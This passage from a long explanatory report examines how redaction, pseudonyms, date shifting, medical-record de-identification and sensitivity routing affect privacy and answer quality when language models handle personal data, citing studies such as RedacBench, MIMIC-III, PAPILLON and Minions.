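Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the decline on consumer complaints may have come from plausible but irrelevant names, which gave the model more to confuse. They also outline a comparison of masking single entities, longer spans and everything sensitive, but report no scores for it. *CIPHER* shows that filling gaps can help or hurt, but it is of little use for choosing between typed labels and consistent pseudonyms.

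### Similar text is not a correct answer

*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) reports the most favourable figures for surrogates. It describes a program that runs on the user's device, replaces personal details before a message goes to a model, and puts the real ones back into the reply. In a test on 1,123 synthetic queries containing invented personal details, the queries had a BERTScore of 94.85% with surrogates, compared with 81.59% with typed labels from Presidio, the redaction tool mentioned earlier.

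BERTScore uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are in meaning. Here it was used to compare the original query with the altered one, so the scores don't directly measure the quality of the model's answers. "Ashley Wise" is more similar to "Sarah Mitchell" than [PERSON] is, which leads to a higher score. The surrogate version of Maria's complaint would probably also score highly, even though its false dates reverse the decision. Jathanna considers the score a reliable proxy for answer quality but acknowledges that it doesn't measure that quality, and leaves a user study for later.

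*CIPHER* gives some reason to doubt the proxy. Filling the gaps in consumer complaints increased the overlap in wording between answers and reference answers by 5.3 points on average, but the share of answers that a judging model accepted fell by 7.6 points. *CIPHER* used a different measure of similarity and applied it to answers instead of queries, but the result shows that text can become more similar to a reference while becoming less correct.

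*SurrogateShield* makes an exception when a false value would spoil the answer. If a user asks for pharmacies near a street address, replacing the city would produce a useless list, so the program shifts the house number by two to eight instead. For sensitive subjects such as abortion or domestic violence, it drops the exception and hides the location fully. This protects the user's privacy better but may direct them to a shelter in the wrong city.

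The same caution applies to other values. The system in *CAMP* replaces salaries with random ones from a realistic range, which could change the answer to a question about a loan or a tax band. Surrogates can also conflict with the surrounding text. *Semantically-Aware LLM Agent to Enhance Privacy in Conversational AI Services* (2025) notes this risk and describes a system that replaces only some private details to limit it. If a filter changes Maria's branch from Leeds to Bristol but leaves in a remark about Yorkshire, a model may detect the conflict or make up an explanation for it.

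Surrogates have an advantage when a filter misses a name, because the missed name looks like another invented one. They may also make it harder for a model to recall a well-known case from training. Maier and colleagues gave a model redacted court judgments and asked it to pick a person's real name from ten candidates. It was right 34% of the time with typed labels and 11% with surrogates, close to the 10% expected from guessing. But anyone who can detect the names could replace every surrogate with [PERSON] and recover the typed-label version exactly, so this protection works only if the attacker doesn't think to do that.

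### Hiding facts as well as words

All five methods replace words, but a text can still convey a fact after the words that named it are replaced. In every version of Maria's complaint, for example, a brother took money from his sister's account. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026), a study published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested how well models could remove facts. It covers 514 texts, mostly emails from Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state, and lists 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from them. It also includes 187 policies stating what counts as sensitive, from instructors' names to all strategic business information.

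Their security score is the percentage of sensitive facts that a reader can no longer infer after redaction. The utility score is the percentage of other facts that a reader still can. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged what remained inferable. These are the results when GPT-5-mini did the redacting:

| Method | Security | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Masking words | 41.8 | 75.8 |
| Rewriting the text once | 63.4 | 57.2 |
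| Rewriting it twice | 80.9 | 37.6 |

The combination in the last row had the highest security in the main comparison, but it destroyed nearly two-thirds of the facts that the policy allowed. Masking left more than half of the sensitive facts in place, and switching to a stronger model hardly helped. GPT-5 masked slightly less securely than the smaller GPT-5-mini.

The utility score counts every harmless fact equally, whether or not anyone needs it, so a utility of 37.6% doesn't mean that 62.4% of tasks would fail. The remaining text might be enough to summarize an email's general subject but not to answer a question about one deadline. Still, a designer who asks a model to "remove anything sensitive" should expect it to remove much harmless information too.

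Errors in finding identifiers may matter more than how they are replaced. Maier and colleagues combined 15 detectors using two rules. The broad rule replaced anything that any detector flagged, and the majority rule replaced only what at least eight flagged. They ran a name-finding tool on the original texts and on the versions with surrogates. For court judgments, agreement between the two runs was 0.48 with the broad rule and 0.90 with the majority rule. The broad rule misses fewer identifiers but replaces far more text that isn't identifying.

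*RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical-support assistant at a government agency. A filter there mistook two common Romanian words for usernames and masked them throughout the agency's support records. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the error degraded about 3,000 passages.

### Tasks that lose little

Many everyday tasks don't require an AI model to know who people are. In a 2025 experiment, a filter replaced names, places and organizations in prompts with consistent pseudonyms such as PERSON_1. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B used these prompts to write personal introductions, cover letters and business emails, and a program then restored the original details in the finished text. The filter hid 97% to 99% of the details it had identified. GPT-4o rated the results on a ten-point scale.

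The average rating fell from 9.95 to 9.37 for GPT-4o's texts and from 9.76 to 8.41 for Llama's. Many users would probably accept a loss of roughly one point. Restoring the original identifiers was essential, since texts that still contained the labels scored about 3.

The experiment also compared replacement methods, and texts from both writing models scored lower with surrogates than with plain labels. GPT-4o's texts scored at most 8.69 with surrogates, and 4.61 when a small model chose them. Adding a short description to each label, such as "a large software company", raised GPT-4o's score slightly, to as much as 9.70, but lowered Llama's. The descriptions also made the hidden details easier to guess. These scores are more direct evidence about answer quality than a BERTScore, and they support the opposite conclusion.

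The prompts were synthetic and nobody checked the letters for invented facts, so the true loss could be larger. But the result makes sense, because a model can write good paragraphs for a cover letter around placeholders like PERSON_1 and ORG_1. Cover letters lost the most of the three, probably because a good one responds to what the employer does.

Redaction can have just as little effect on classification. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained three language models on original cases from the European Court of Human Rights to predict whether the court had found a violation, then tested them on redacted cases. Scores on the originals ranged from 0.84 to 0.86, and replacing identifying details with typed labels, random strings or rows of X's lowered them by at most 0.03. Cases had 86 such details on average, and the loss was not noticeably larger in the cases with the most.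 Redaction also had little effect in most conditions of a second test, which involved recognizing a doctor's purpose in a single remark.

These findings are consistent with the collapse that Pal and colleagues saw in the object-swapping puzzles. Whether a state violated someone's rights depends mainly on what happened, and a classifier can often recognize that without knowing which [PERSON] did it. Saha and colleagues did not test questions about who did what, so their results shouldn't reassure a bank that wants to match a complaint to earlier ones.

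Typed labels sometimes improve results. At the agency in *RAGAL*, the assistant answered technical questions using records of past support requests. When those records contained real values, it tended to copy an earlier client's project code into the new answer, although the new client needed only the earlier solution. After masking, it produced a template with a space for the code, and its answers improved in the evaluation.

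### A rule for each kind of task

The evidence supports choosing a replacement based on which relationships the task uses. The table is a starting point to adjust after testing on real examples.

| Task | Suitable replacement |
|---|---|
| Sorting single documents by topic or tone | Typed labels |
| Drafting a letter or email | Consistent pseudonyms, with the originals restored afterwards |
| Reusing solutions from old cases | Typed labels |
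| Working out who did what, or linking records | Consistent pseudonyms, with one mapping for all the records |
| Comparing dates or amounts | Relative days, or ranges that don't straddle a limit in the rules |
| Answering questions about a real place or organization | An abstraction that is precise enough, or the original |
| Sharing text in which a filter may have missed names | Surrogates, with a notice that they are false |

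Replacing dates and amounts with surrogates generated independently of each other is a poor choice whenever someone will reason about those values, because a false date can lead to a wrong answer that looks well supported, where a blank may prevent an answer.

Many tasks need a mixture. For the bank, a filter could delete the branch, use pseudonyms for the people and the account, count days from the opening of the account, and give the amount as a range:

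> On Day 1 Person A opened Account A. On Day 8 her brother, Person B, withdrew between £1,000 and £5,000 from Account A. Person A reported it on Day 10. Person B says she had agreed.

This version contains enough information for the model to apply the seven-day rule and identify the dispute as one about consent. A relative or a colleague at the branch might still recognize the case whichever labels are used, because the story itself is a quasi-identifier.

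## De-identifying medical records

Much of the research on hiding identifiers comes from medicine. De-identification removes or alters identifying details in a medical record so that a reader can't readily tell who the patient is. American hospitals have a strong reason to do it, because HIPAA's privacy rules stop applying to a record once it meets the de-identification standard. Hospitals can then share the record with researchers or a software company.

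### Safe Harbor and expert determination

Hospitals can meet the standard in two ways. Under the first, Safe Harbor, they must remove 18 types of identifier listed in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, the current online text of the regulation. The list covers details about the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. Most entries, such as names, phone numbers, email addresses, account numbers and full-face photographs, have little medical value.

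The entries for places, dates and ages remove more context. Under Safe Harbor, a hospital must delete every place smaller than a state, but may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. It must reduce dates about the patient to the year and merge all ages over 89 into one group. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* confirms that these rules cover the dates of laboratory tests and identifiers in free text. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify someone, so it couldn't, for example, keep a note that a patient was "former president of the State University".

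Safe Harbor is milder in some ways than the filter in the referral case. "Mozambique" could probably stay, because the rule only removes places smaller than a state. "Mining engineer" could probably stay too, unless the hospital knew that the job identified the patient, and so could "nine days earlier", which contains no date. But if the doctor had written that the patient flew home on 2 March and had dated the letter 11 March, Safe Harbor would reduce both dates to "2026", and nobody could work out that they were nine days apart.

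The second route is expert determination, in which someone with statistical training must conclude that the risk of the expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small" and document the analysis. The rules set no numerical threshold. HHS says experts consider how stable a detail is, whether outsiders can find it in a source that also gives names, and how many people share it. A birth date is risky by all three measures, while a blood glucose reading changes constantly and rarely appears in public records. HHS cites estimates that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code together single out over half of US residents, while year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04%.

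An expert can therefore keep a detail that a study needs and make others less precise. HHS gives the example of one dataset with detailed locations and five-year age bands, and another with exact ages and vague locations. The hospital may share both if the expert is satisfied that nobody could merge them to identify a patient.

HHS acknowledges that de-identification loses information and suggests choosing methods that lose less, but neither route requires the resulting data to be useful. A hospital that wants a minimum level of quality, like the one Zhou and colleagues used in their search for the least revealing prompt, has to set its own.

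The regulation also allows a "limited data set", which can keep full dates, towns and ZIP codes but not names or street addresses. Hospitals may share it only for research, public health or their own operations, and the recipient must sign an agreement not to identify or contact the patients. HIPAA still covers this data, and the hospital relies on the agreement as well as deletion to protect patients' privacy.

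### Moving the dates

Date shifting replaces each real date with a false one, usually by adding or subtracting a random number of days. Its effect depends on whether all of a patient's dates move by the same amount. If they don't, a rash that followed an antibiotic may appear to have come before it, and a doctor could wrongly rule out the drug as the cause.

| Event | Original | All moved 40 days later | Moved separately | Reduced to the year |
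|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts amoxicillin | 10 January 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 19 January 2026 | 2026 |
| Rash appears | 16 January 2026 | 25 February 2026 | 12 January 2026 | 2026 |
| Rash has gone | 30 January 2026 | 11 March 2026 | 2 February 2026 | 2026 |

Shifting all the dates by the same amount keeps the rash six days after the first dose, so the drug remains a possible cause. But the reader no longer knows the real dates, and couldn't tell whether other patients on the ward had a rash in the same week. Shifting each date separately makes the rash seem to start a week before the drug, and a doctor would reasonably rule the drug out. If the record keeps only the year, the gap could be six days or six months, and the order is clear only if the record happens to list events in sequence. The doctor can at least see that the dates are missing.

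*Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (2008) describes software that replaces most identifiers with labels but shifts dates rather than deleting them, because readers need them to follow a patient's stay and the course of the illness. The software also shifts years, although HIPAA doesn't require this, because a note that someone had heart bypass surgery in 1996 could greatly narrow down who the patient is.

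*MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* describes how date shifting works in a widely used collection of American hospital records. All of a patient's dates move by the same random offset, to between 2100 and 2200, which preserves intervals, the time of day, the day of the week and the approximate season. Patients over 89 appear to be more than 300 years old. A person would see at once that such an age is false, but a program that calculates risk from age might use it anyway.

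Some questions can be answered only with real dates. *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* (2022) gives the example of a study of how patients delay each other's care on a busy day. If de-identification shifts each patient's dates by a different amount, researchers can't tell which patients were in the hospital at the same time.

Cohen, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the effects of pseudonymisation on epidemiological research reliability*, measured these effects using records of nearly four million hospital stays in the Paris region. They altered the dates in several ways and repeated six typical kinds of study. Shifting all of a patient's dates together by up to 100 days hardly changed survival curves for pancreatic cancer or estimates of how age, sex and treatment affected survival. A method that grouped cancer patients by their course of care gave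 identical groups even with shifts of up to 1,000 days. But shifts of more than seven days blurred the winter peaks of flu and bronchiolitis.

Moving the dates of birth, death and each hospital stay separately could reverse the order of two stays, and it distorted the survival curves. Cohen and colleagues advise against it for any study that follows patients over time.

Moving all the dates together did the least damage but also gave the least protection. The researchers simulated an attacker who knew a patient's sex, birth date, hospitals and exact dates of stay. Moving the dates together only slightly reduced the share of records this attacker could single out, however large the shift. Moving the birth date or the stays separately reduced it by a factor of two to four. Guaranteeing that every record looked like at least four others would have required deleting more than 99% of the original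 records.

Sharing fewer patients' records helped much more, but only against some attackers. An attacker looking for a random patient succeeded 94% of the time with the full, unaltered data. When the data covered only patients with a single disease, the median success rate was 0.8%, mainly because the person was usually not in the dataset. If the attacker knew that the person was in it, the median was 100%. Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest giving researchers a random sample of the eligible patients, so that outsiders can't be sure who is included.

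### Housing notes read by GPT-4

The Paris study used structured data, where dates are in known fields. Doctors' notes are harder, because a model has to interpret dates and places within sentences. *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health* (Ralevski, Taiyab and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, on 539 notes about pregnant women. The model had to determine whether each woman's housing was unstable or had been in the past. Hospitals want this information because unstable housing raises the risk of complications such as preterm birth, and structured records rarely contain it.

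The researchers ran the model on the original notes and on two de-identified versions, one of which kept the real dates. Recall is the share of notes describing current housing instability that the model flagged. Precision is the share of flagged notes that described current housing instability.

| Version of the notes | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.906 | 0.831 |
| De-identified, real dates kept | 0.834 | 0.849 |
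| Fully de-identified | 0.812 | 0.862 |

GPT-4 missed 42 of the 223 notes describing current instability, up from 21. Ralevski and colleagues attribute the small rise in precision to GPT-4 giving slightly different answers on each run.

The fall in recall appeared to have two causes. In several notes, the de-identification software had replaced the city or county where a woman lived with the name of a medical facility, and in one case with the name of a jail. The model then sometimes concluded that she had no stable home, or failed to recognize that the note was about housing. In other notes, shifted dates made past housing instability look current. Moving every date by the same amount shouldn't do this, so presumably the software shifted some dates in those notes by different amounts, or masked the ones it couldn't shift.

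Most of the extra misses came from changes to details other than dates. With the real dates kept, the model missed 16 more notes than it did on the originals. Altering the dates added only five more, which could easily be run-to-run variation, so the study is weak evidence about date shifting in particular.

The comparison may also somewhat favour the original notes. Human reviewers set the correct labels after comparing their own answers with GPT-4's to look for notes they had missed. GPT-4 probably ran on the original notes at that stage, in which case the labels would tend to agree with its answers on them. Still, GPT-4 found more cases in the de-identified notes than the reviewers found in their first pass over the originals, which had a recall of 0.718.

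GPT-4 is several generations old, so these figures shouldn't be taken as estimates for current models. A stronger model might be more likely to detect the error when a pregnant woman seems to live in a hospital, but probably not when the false location is plausible.

### Medical facts removed by mistake

The housing study mostly concerns details that the software was supposed to change. De-identification tools also remove text that identifies nobody, partly because developers are under strong pressure to miss nothing. Maier and colleagues point out that a tool can find nearly all identifiers and still leave many documents exposed. Suppose a hospital discharge summary contains 70 identifying words and a tool has a 99% chance of catching each one. If the errors are independent, about half of such summaries will still contain at least one identifier. To reduce that number, a developer may well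 accept some unnecessary deletions.

Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, examined what these deletions contain. They used 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, with invented names and other details replacing those that had been removed, and 204 letters referring patients to rheumatologists in Alberta, Canada. For each of three tools and each set of records, a computer scientist and a physician reviewed 500 words that the tool had wrongly changed or removed. Physicians then rated each medically relevant loss as high impact if it could affect diagnosis or treatment.

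| Records | Tool | Medically relevant, out of 500 | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral letters | Deidentify (modified) | 22 | 15 |
| Referral letters | ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 14 | 10 |
| Referral letters | Llama 3.3 | 89 | 67 |
| Discharge summaries | Deidentify | 444 | 387 |
| Discharge summaries | ClinicalBERT | 263 | 218 |
| Discharge summaries | Llama 3.3 | 252 | 195 |

The relevant information lost included drug names and doses, and in one example the word "stop" from "stop smoking". Physicians rated between 68% and 87% of these losses as high impact.

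The numbers for the two kinds of record differ so much partly because of what counted as a mistake. In the letters, Aghakasiri and colleagues treated only patients' details as identifying, so removing a doctor's name or a clinic's phone number counted as an error. Such details made up well over half of the first two tools' wrong removals.

The table can also mislead readers about which tool is worst. Llama 3.3, a general language model from Meta, had the highest share of medically relevant losses in the letters but made far fewer mistakes overall, 2,404 compared with 18,485 and 29,609 for the other two. Scaling up from the samples gives about two medically relevant losses per letter for Llama and about four for each of the others, so a hospital that looked only at the sample of 500 would choose the wrong tool.

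### Measuring the lost information

Precision and recall are poor measures of this problem because they count every word equally. If one tool wrongly deletes ten instances of "the" and another wrongly deletes ten drug names, their precision can be identical. Accuracy, the share of all words that a tool treats correctly, is even less informative because most words in a record identify nobody. Presidio had an accuracy of 92% on the discharge summaries even though it wrongly removed more than 100 words from the average summary.

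An earlier measure, designed to capture medical content directly, uses a language model to predict which diagnosis codes apply to a record before and after de-identification, then compares the two lists. This would catch the deletion of the word "diabetes", but changing a dose or removing a test result or the patient's job usually leaves the codes the same. Aghakasiri and colleagues compared the measure's scores with people's judgements of how much medical information each record had kept. The correlation was −0.34 for the letters and 0.04 for the discharge summaries, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

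They proposed a replacement called CIRE (Clinical Information Retention Evaluation), which works in four steps:

1. A program lines up the original and de-identified texts.
2. It cuts both into matching pieces of 20 words or word fragments. The researchers had planned to compare sentences, but scanning errors made it hard to tell where sentences ended.
3. Llama 3.3 judges whether each piece has lost or changed any medically meaningful information.
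4. The score is the share of pieces that have not.

CIRE correlated much better with people's judgments, at 0.78 for the letters and 0.40 for the summaries, although this test covered only ten of each. It still made many mistakes on individual pieces. In the letters the researchers used to develop it, CIRE missed 36 of the 89 pieces that had lost medical information. In the summaries Llama had de-identified, only eight of its 72 alarms were correct.

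On the full set of letters, the three tools scored between 0.90 and 0.95 on CIRE. An average letter contains about 38 pieces, so even a score of 0.95 means that roughly two pieces per letter lost medical information. Most of a letter is text that no tool would change, which raises the average. The ranking also depended on which model was the judge. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge, ClinicalBERT with Presidio fell from first place to last.

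A more fundamental limit is that CIRE measures whether a tool deleted more than it should have, but not whether the list of things to delete was right for the task. The judging model is instructed to ignore missing locations and missing dates of tests and symptoms, so the referral letter could lose both Mozambique and the date of the flight and still get a perfect score.

Unintended deletions look easier to fix. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 1,000 discharge summaries. Three of these models, all variants of an older design called BERT, achieved precision and recall of 0.99 on new summaries from the same source. Two large general models given only instructions and an example had precision of 0.75 and 0.80, and were more than a hundred times slower. However, the small models had learned the format of these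 particular records, and their performance fell substantially on identifiers from other cultures until the researchers trained them on such identifiers too.

### Invented text

A generative model that writes out a new copy of a record can add text that wasn't in the original, unlike a model that only marks words for deletion. Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, tested five general language models and four specialized tools on 3,650 records, mainly reports on scans and tissue samples, from a group of hospitals in Oxford.

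Google's small Gemma 7B model inserted invented text throughout. It gave a patient a "prior trauma-related injury sustained one month back", and in other places added treatment advice or translated the record into another language. Two other small models, Phi-3-mini and Llama 3 8B, added explanations of their work or long strings of punctuation, but the researchers saw none of this once the instructions included ten examples. They found no invented text from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or the specialized tools.

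Readers have no reason to question an invented injury, just as they have no reason to question a false date. All five language models are now old, and current ones may not make this error. The small models also removed too much. At its best, Llama 3 8B found 99% of the identifying words, but fewer than 8% of the words it removed were identifying. The deletions included diagnoses and symptoms.

Training can make even a small generative model much more faithful. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* (2025) reports that a version of Mistral 7B left names in only four of 3,000 emergency department notes. The researchers checked for unwanted changes using BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording with a maximum of 1. The score stayed above 0.98 in the later stages of training, which rules out the wholesale invention seen with Gemma, but the model could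 still have changed a single dose because that would barely affect the score.

A hospital can avoid the problem by having the model list the words to remove and letting an ordinary program delete them. If the model must rewrite the text, a program can compare the rewrite with the original and reject it if it adds any words other than the permitted labels.

### Studies that found little loss

De-identified records can work well for training models. *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models* (2024) compared a model trained on real medical text with one trained on text in which software had replaced the identifiers. The researchers then trained and tested both models on five medical language tasks, using real and altered versions of the data. They found no case in which using altered data throughout harmed performance, but there was limited evidence that a model first trained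 on real text sometimes did slightly better when real data was also used in the later stage.

This is consistent with the housing study. A model trained on thousands of records can learn the general link between symptoms and a diagnosis code even if some towns and dates are false, because the errors aren't consistently in one direction. Someone using a model to decide about one woman's housing has only her notes, so an error in them can directly affect the decision.

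The Paris data shows the same difference. Shifting birth dates separately changed individual patients' ages, sometimes by years, but barely changed the average age of all hospital patients. Among the bronchiolitis patients, who were mainly small children, a shift of up to 1,000 days badly distorted even the average. The favourable results therefore support using de-identified records for training and for many studies of large groups, but they provide little evidence about whether a model can safely advise on a patient's care from an altered record.

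Even for research, a hospital should check that de-identification hasn't altered what is being studied. *Decoding the hallmarks of GLP-1RA weight-loss super-responders* (2026), a study of weight-loss drugs, used expert determination and preserved the intervals between events by moving each patient's dates back by 1 to 31 days. It also replaced every body mass index above 40 with "40+". On that measure, a patient whose index fell from 52 to 43 would appear to have lost no weight.

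### Choices for a hospital

The simplest improvement is to preserve the intervals between dates. A hospital can shift all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, including dates in free text and the date of the note itself, or replace each date with the number of days since admission. If the software can't interpret a date, it should replace it with a visible label such as [DATE]. For research on epidemics, the shift has to be small, or the hospital can share real dates in a limited data set. Shifting dates together gives little protection against someone who knows the patient's history, so the hospital should also restrict who receives the data.

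Places need similar care. In the housing study, replacing a town's name with "her home town" would have avoided the errors with medical facilities and the jail.

The filter should not remove disease names or doses. Many medical terms, such as Parkinson's disease and the names of fractures named after surgeons, look like identifiers, and HHS notes that "5/97" in a record could be a date or a ratio. In the Oxford study, GPT-4 did much worse on reports of bone and joint X-rays, which contain many such names, than on standardized tissue reports. Aghakasiri and colleagues suggest a second stage that checks each proposed removal for medical relevance. A fixed list of protected terms would take fewer resources, but it would leave the surname of a patient named Parkinson in the record, so the check has to consider the surrounding words.

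Filters could also leave more staff names in place. Of the 6,901 names in the Oxford records, only 31 belonged to patients, and nearly all the others belonged to health care staff. HIPAA doesn't require hospitals to remove clinicians' names, and a reviewer may need them to find out who made a decision. If other privacy laws protect those names, the hospital can replace them with consistent pseudonyms.

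For direct care, the best choice is usually the identified record with strict control over who can see it. HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule, which exempts disclosures to providers for treatment, already requires hospitals to limit staff access by role. A model can work under similar limits, particularly if it runs on the hospital's own systems. Ralevski and colleagues kept all versions of the housing notes in the hospital group's secure cloud environment, so a hospital with a similar setup could use the originals to decide whom to help.

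If a hospital uses de-identified records to look for patients who need help, it can keep a code that links each record to the original. HIPAA allows this as long as the code isn't derived from information about the patient and the hospital doesn't disclose how to reverse it. A nurse can then open the full record whenever the model flags someone. This would catch the mistake if the model wrongly flagged a woman as living in a jail, but it wouldn't help the women in the 42 notes that GPT-4 missed, because nobody would have a reason to look them up. The hospital would also need to check a sample of the records that the model didn't flag.

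## Deciding which model may see sensitive data

A hospital that can run a model on its own systems doesn't have to alter every record. With sensitivity routing, it can keep the sensitive records in-house and send the rest to a stronger model elsewhere, but this often means that a weaker model handles the sensitive records.

### How a router works

A typical router takes three steps:

1. It searches the request for sensitive details, often with fixed patterns for items such as phone numbers and a small model for names and descriptions.
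2. It assigns the request to a class, such as safe, sensitive or private.
3. It sends the request to a local model, to a remote model after rewriting it, or to a remote model in a protected environment that hides the data from the server's operator.

EdgeClaw, a drop-in replacement for the AI agent OpenClaw, uses three such classes. It sends safe data straight to the cloud, masks sensitive data before sending it, and processes private data entirely on the device. It classifies every user message, tool call and tool result, since an agent may open a medical file halfway through a harmless-looking task.

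*ComplianceGate* (2026) describes a router that also considers how difficult a request is. Requests with personal data stay on local infrastructure, and harder requests go to larger models. If the classifier is less than 80% confident, the router treats the request as both personal and complex and sends it to the strongest local model. This rule handles doubtful cases well, but it can't help when the classifier is confident and wrong.

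Even on simple text, detectors find some kinds of sensitive data more reliably than others. The detector in *LLM-Redactor* (2026) caught every email address and phone number in a set of test messages but missed 12.3% of people's names and 25.9% of organizations' names.

### What routing costs in errors

Suppose a company handles 1,000 requests, of which 200 are sensitive. Its remote model errs on 5% of requests and its local model on 20%. The router flags 180 of the sensitive requests and, by mistake, 80 harmless ones. Everything it flags goes to the local model.

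| Requests | Number | Model | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, flagged | 180 | Local | 36 |
| Sensitive, missed | 20 | Remote | 1 |
| Harmless, flagged | 80 | Local | 16 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 720 | Remote | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 89 |

The remote model alone would have made 50 errors. Routing adds 39 errors, including 12 on harmless requests that the router flagged. The error rate on sensitive requests rises from 5% to 18.5%, and 20 sensitive requests still leave the company.

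A perfect detector would stop those 20 leaks but improve accuracy only slightly. If exactly the 200 sensitive requests went to the local model, there would still be 80 errors in total. Keeping the imperfect detector and halving the local model's error rate would reduce the total to 63. A company worried about wrong answers should therefore probably improve the local model before the detector.

Small models also perform worst when details are missing. In conversations, Zhou and colleagues could redact 85.7% of the sensitive details for GPT-5 but only 19.3% for the smallest model. A company that redacts a request and then sends it to a small local model loses answer quality from both the redaction and the weaker model. If the request stays on trusted hardware, the local model should usually get the full text, along with the files and search tools that the remote model would have had.

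Many routers choose a model by the request's difficulty or cost and ignore how sensitive the data is. In *LLM-Redactor*, a classifier kept 94.4% of messages containing personal data on the local model because they were simple, but only 38.0% of programming requests. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, found that RouteLLM, which trades cost against quality, sent medical requests to the stronger of its two models 31 percentage points less often than other requests of similar length. Chen calls this result exploratory because the labels for medical topics failed a validity check, but it suggests that people with medical questions may get the weaker model even when the router isn't designed to protect their privacy.

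### Routers in agent products

Several agent products released or updated in 2026 include a router, but there is little independent evidence about the routers' mistakes. *MaskClaw* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested EdgeClaw's router on 832 reconstructed app screens. The router sent 15.9% of the screens to the cloud unmasked and 46.0% masked, and kept 38.1% on the device. Its choices matched the expected decision only 40.1% of the time, while always masking would have matched 52.6% of the time.

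That comparison is harsher on the router than it looks. The expected decisions were to allow the screen, mask it or ask the user. The researchers counted the router's "keep on the device" decisions as "ask", which they caution is only a rough match. Roughly half of the mismatches were therefore screens that never left the device. The reported rates imply that about 37 of the 132 screens the router sent unmasked needed masking or the user's consent, and these errors matter most for privacy. Zhao and colleagues were also testing a competing system of their own, which matched 71.7% of the expected decisions.

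Vendors' figures need careful reading. Intel's *Solving the Agentic AI Trilemma* (2026) introduces SuperClaw, which prioritizes local processing for sensitive tasks. The announcement reports 99% accuracy in detecting personal information, while a footnote gives a 95% F1 score, which combines precision and recall. As with medical records, accuracy makes the system look better than F1 does. SuperClaw also achieved more than 92% of the accuracy of cloud-only agents while masking financial data, but that test had only 30 questions.

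The word "router" can also mislead. TechInformed's *Nvidia packages OpenClaw for enterprise control* describes a "privacy router" in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's agent software, that connects agents to cloud models. But the experimental model router on NVIDIA's project page picks the cheapest model likely to answer correctly, and the page doesn't mention sensitivity. According to NVIDIA's documentation for version 0.0.15, agent traffic goes to a cloud model. A buyer should find out which criteria the router uses and where it sends requests by default.

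A router's logs can reveal private information even if the router never makes a mistake. If a log shows that an employee's request went to the model for private data, anyone who can read the log learns that the request was private. Chen surveyed eleven routing systems and found that at least six can record the caller and the chosen model while content logging is off, in several cases by default. An attacker who saw twenty choices by a router that sorts requests by subject could distinguish people who often asked medical questions from people who asked none, with a score of up to 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

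Chen could remove the difference for each request by making a cost-based router use the strong model equally often for sensitive and other requests of the same length. A sensitivity router exists to treat those requests differently, so its operator has to restrict access to the log instead.

### A local model that writes the prompt

Some systems use both a local model and a remote model on the same request. In *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024), the local model reads the user's full message and writes a cleaned prompt for the remote model. The remote model answers that prompt, and the local model combines the answer with the original message.

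The researchers tested this on 237 real chatbot prompts containing personal details. They measured quality as the percentage of answers that a judging model rated at least as good as ChatGPT's original answer.

| Method | Quality | Private details disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, full prompt | 88.2 | 100% |
| PAPILLON with Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini | 85.5 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone, full prompt | 81.5 | None |
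| GPT-4o-mini, redacted prompt | 77.2 | None |

On these mostly everyday writing tasks, the small local model with the full prompt did better than the remote model with a redacted one, so removing the details hurt the answers more than using the weaker model did. The benefit of adding the remote model is less certain, because PAPILLON beat the local model alone by only four points, or about nine prompts, and in a check of 50 answer pairs people agreed with the judging model only about two-thirds of the time.

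Cleaning a prompt can also introduce errors. In one case, the local model asked the remote model to paraphrase a message about a customer's clothes but left out the message. In another, the user wanted an email rewritten, and the local model asked about cheap ways to travel. The remote model can't correct such errors because it never sees the user's original request.

The local model has both the request and the answer, so it could detect that they don't match. But the same model wrote the bad prompt, and Li and colleagues did not measure how often it detects the problem. Travel advice in place of an email should be easy to detect, but a sensible answer to a slightly different medical question would be much harder. Showing the user the cleaned prompt beside the answer would give them a chance to notice what the local model had left out.

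### A remote model that asks the questions

Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025), in *Minions*, reverse the roles. The local model reads the documents, and the remote model directs it without seeing them in full:

1. The remote model receives the question and writes a program that divides the documents into short pieces and attaches a simple instruction to each.
2. The local model carries out the instructions. If a piece contains nothing relevant, it gives no answer.
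3. The remote model receives the remaining answers, with supporting quotations, and either responds to the user or starts another round.

On questions about financial reports, medical records and scientific papers, Llama 8B alone had an average accuracy of 0.444 and GPT-4o alone had 0.724. When the work was divided into simple tasks, the two models together reached 0.709, at less than a fifth of the cost of using GPT-4o alone. When they just chatted, accuracy was 0.630. The division matters because small models struggled with long texts and multi-part instructions.

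This design suits the referral letter better than PAPILLON does. If the remote model links fever after travel to malaria, it can instruct the local model to look for recent trips, even if the local model wouldn't have included one unprompted. The local model could still overlook the trip or report that it found nothing, and the remote model would then be reasoning from a false report it can't check.

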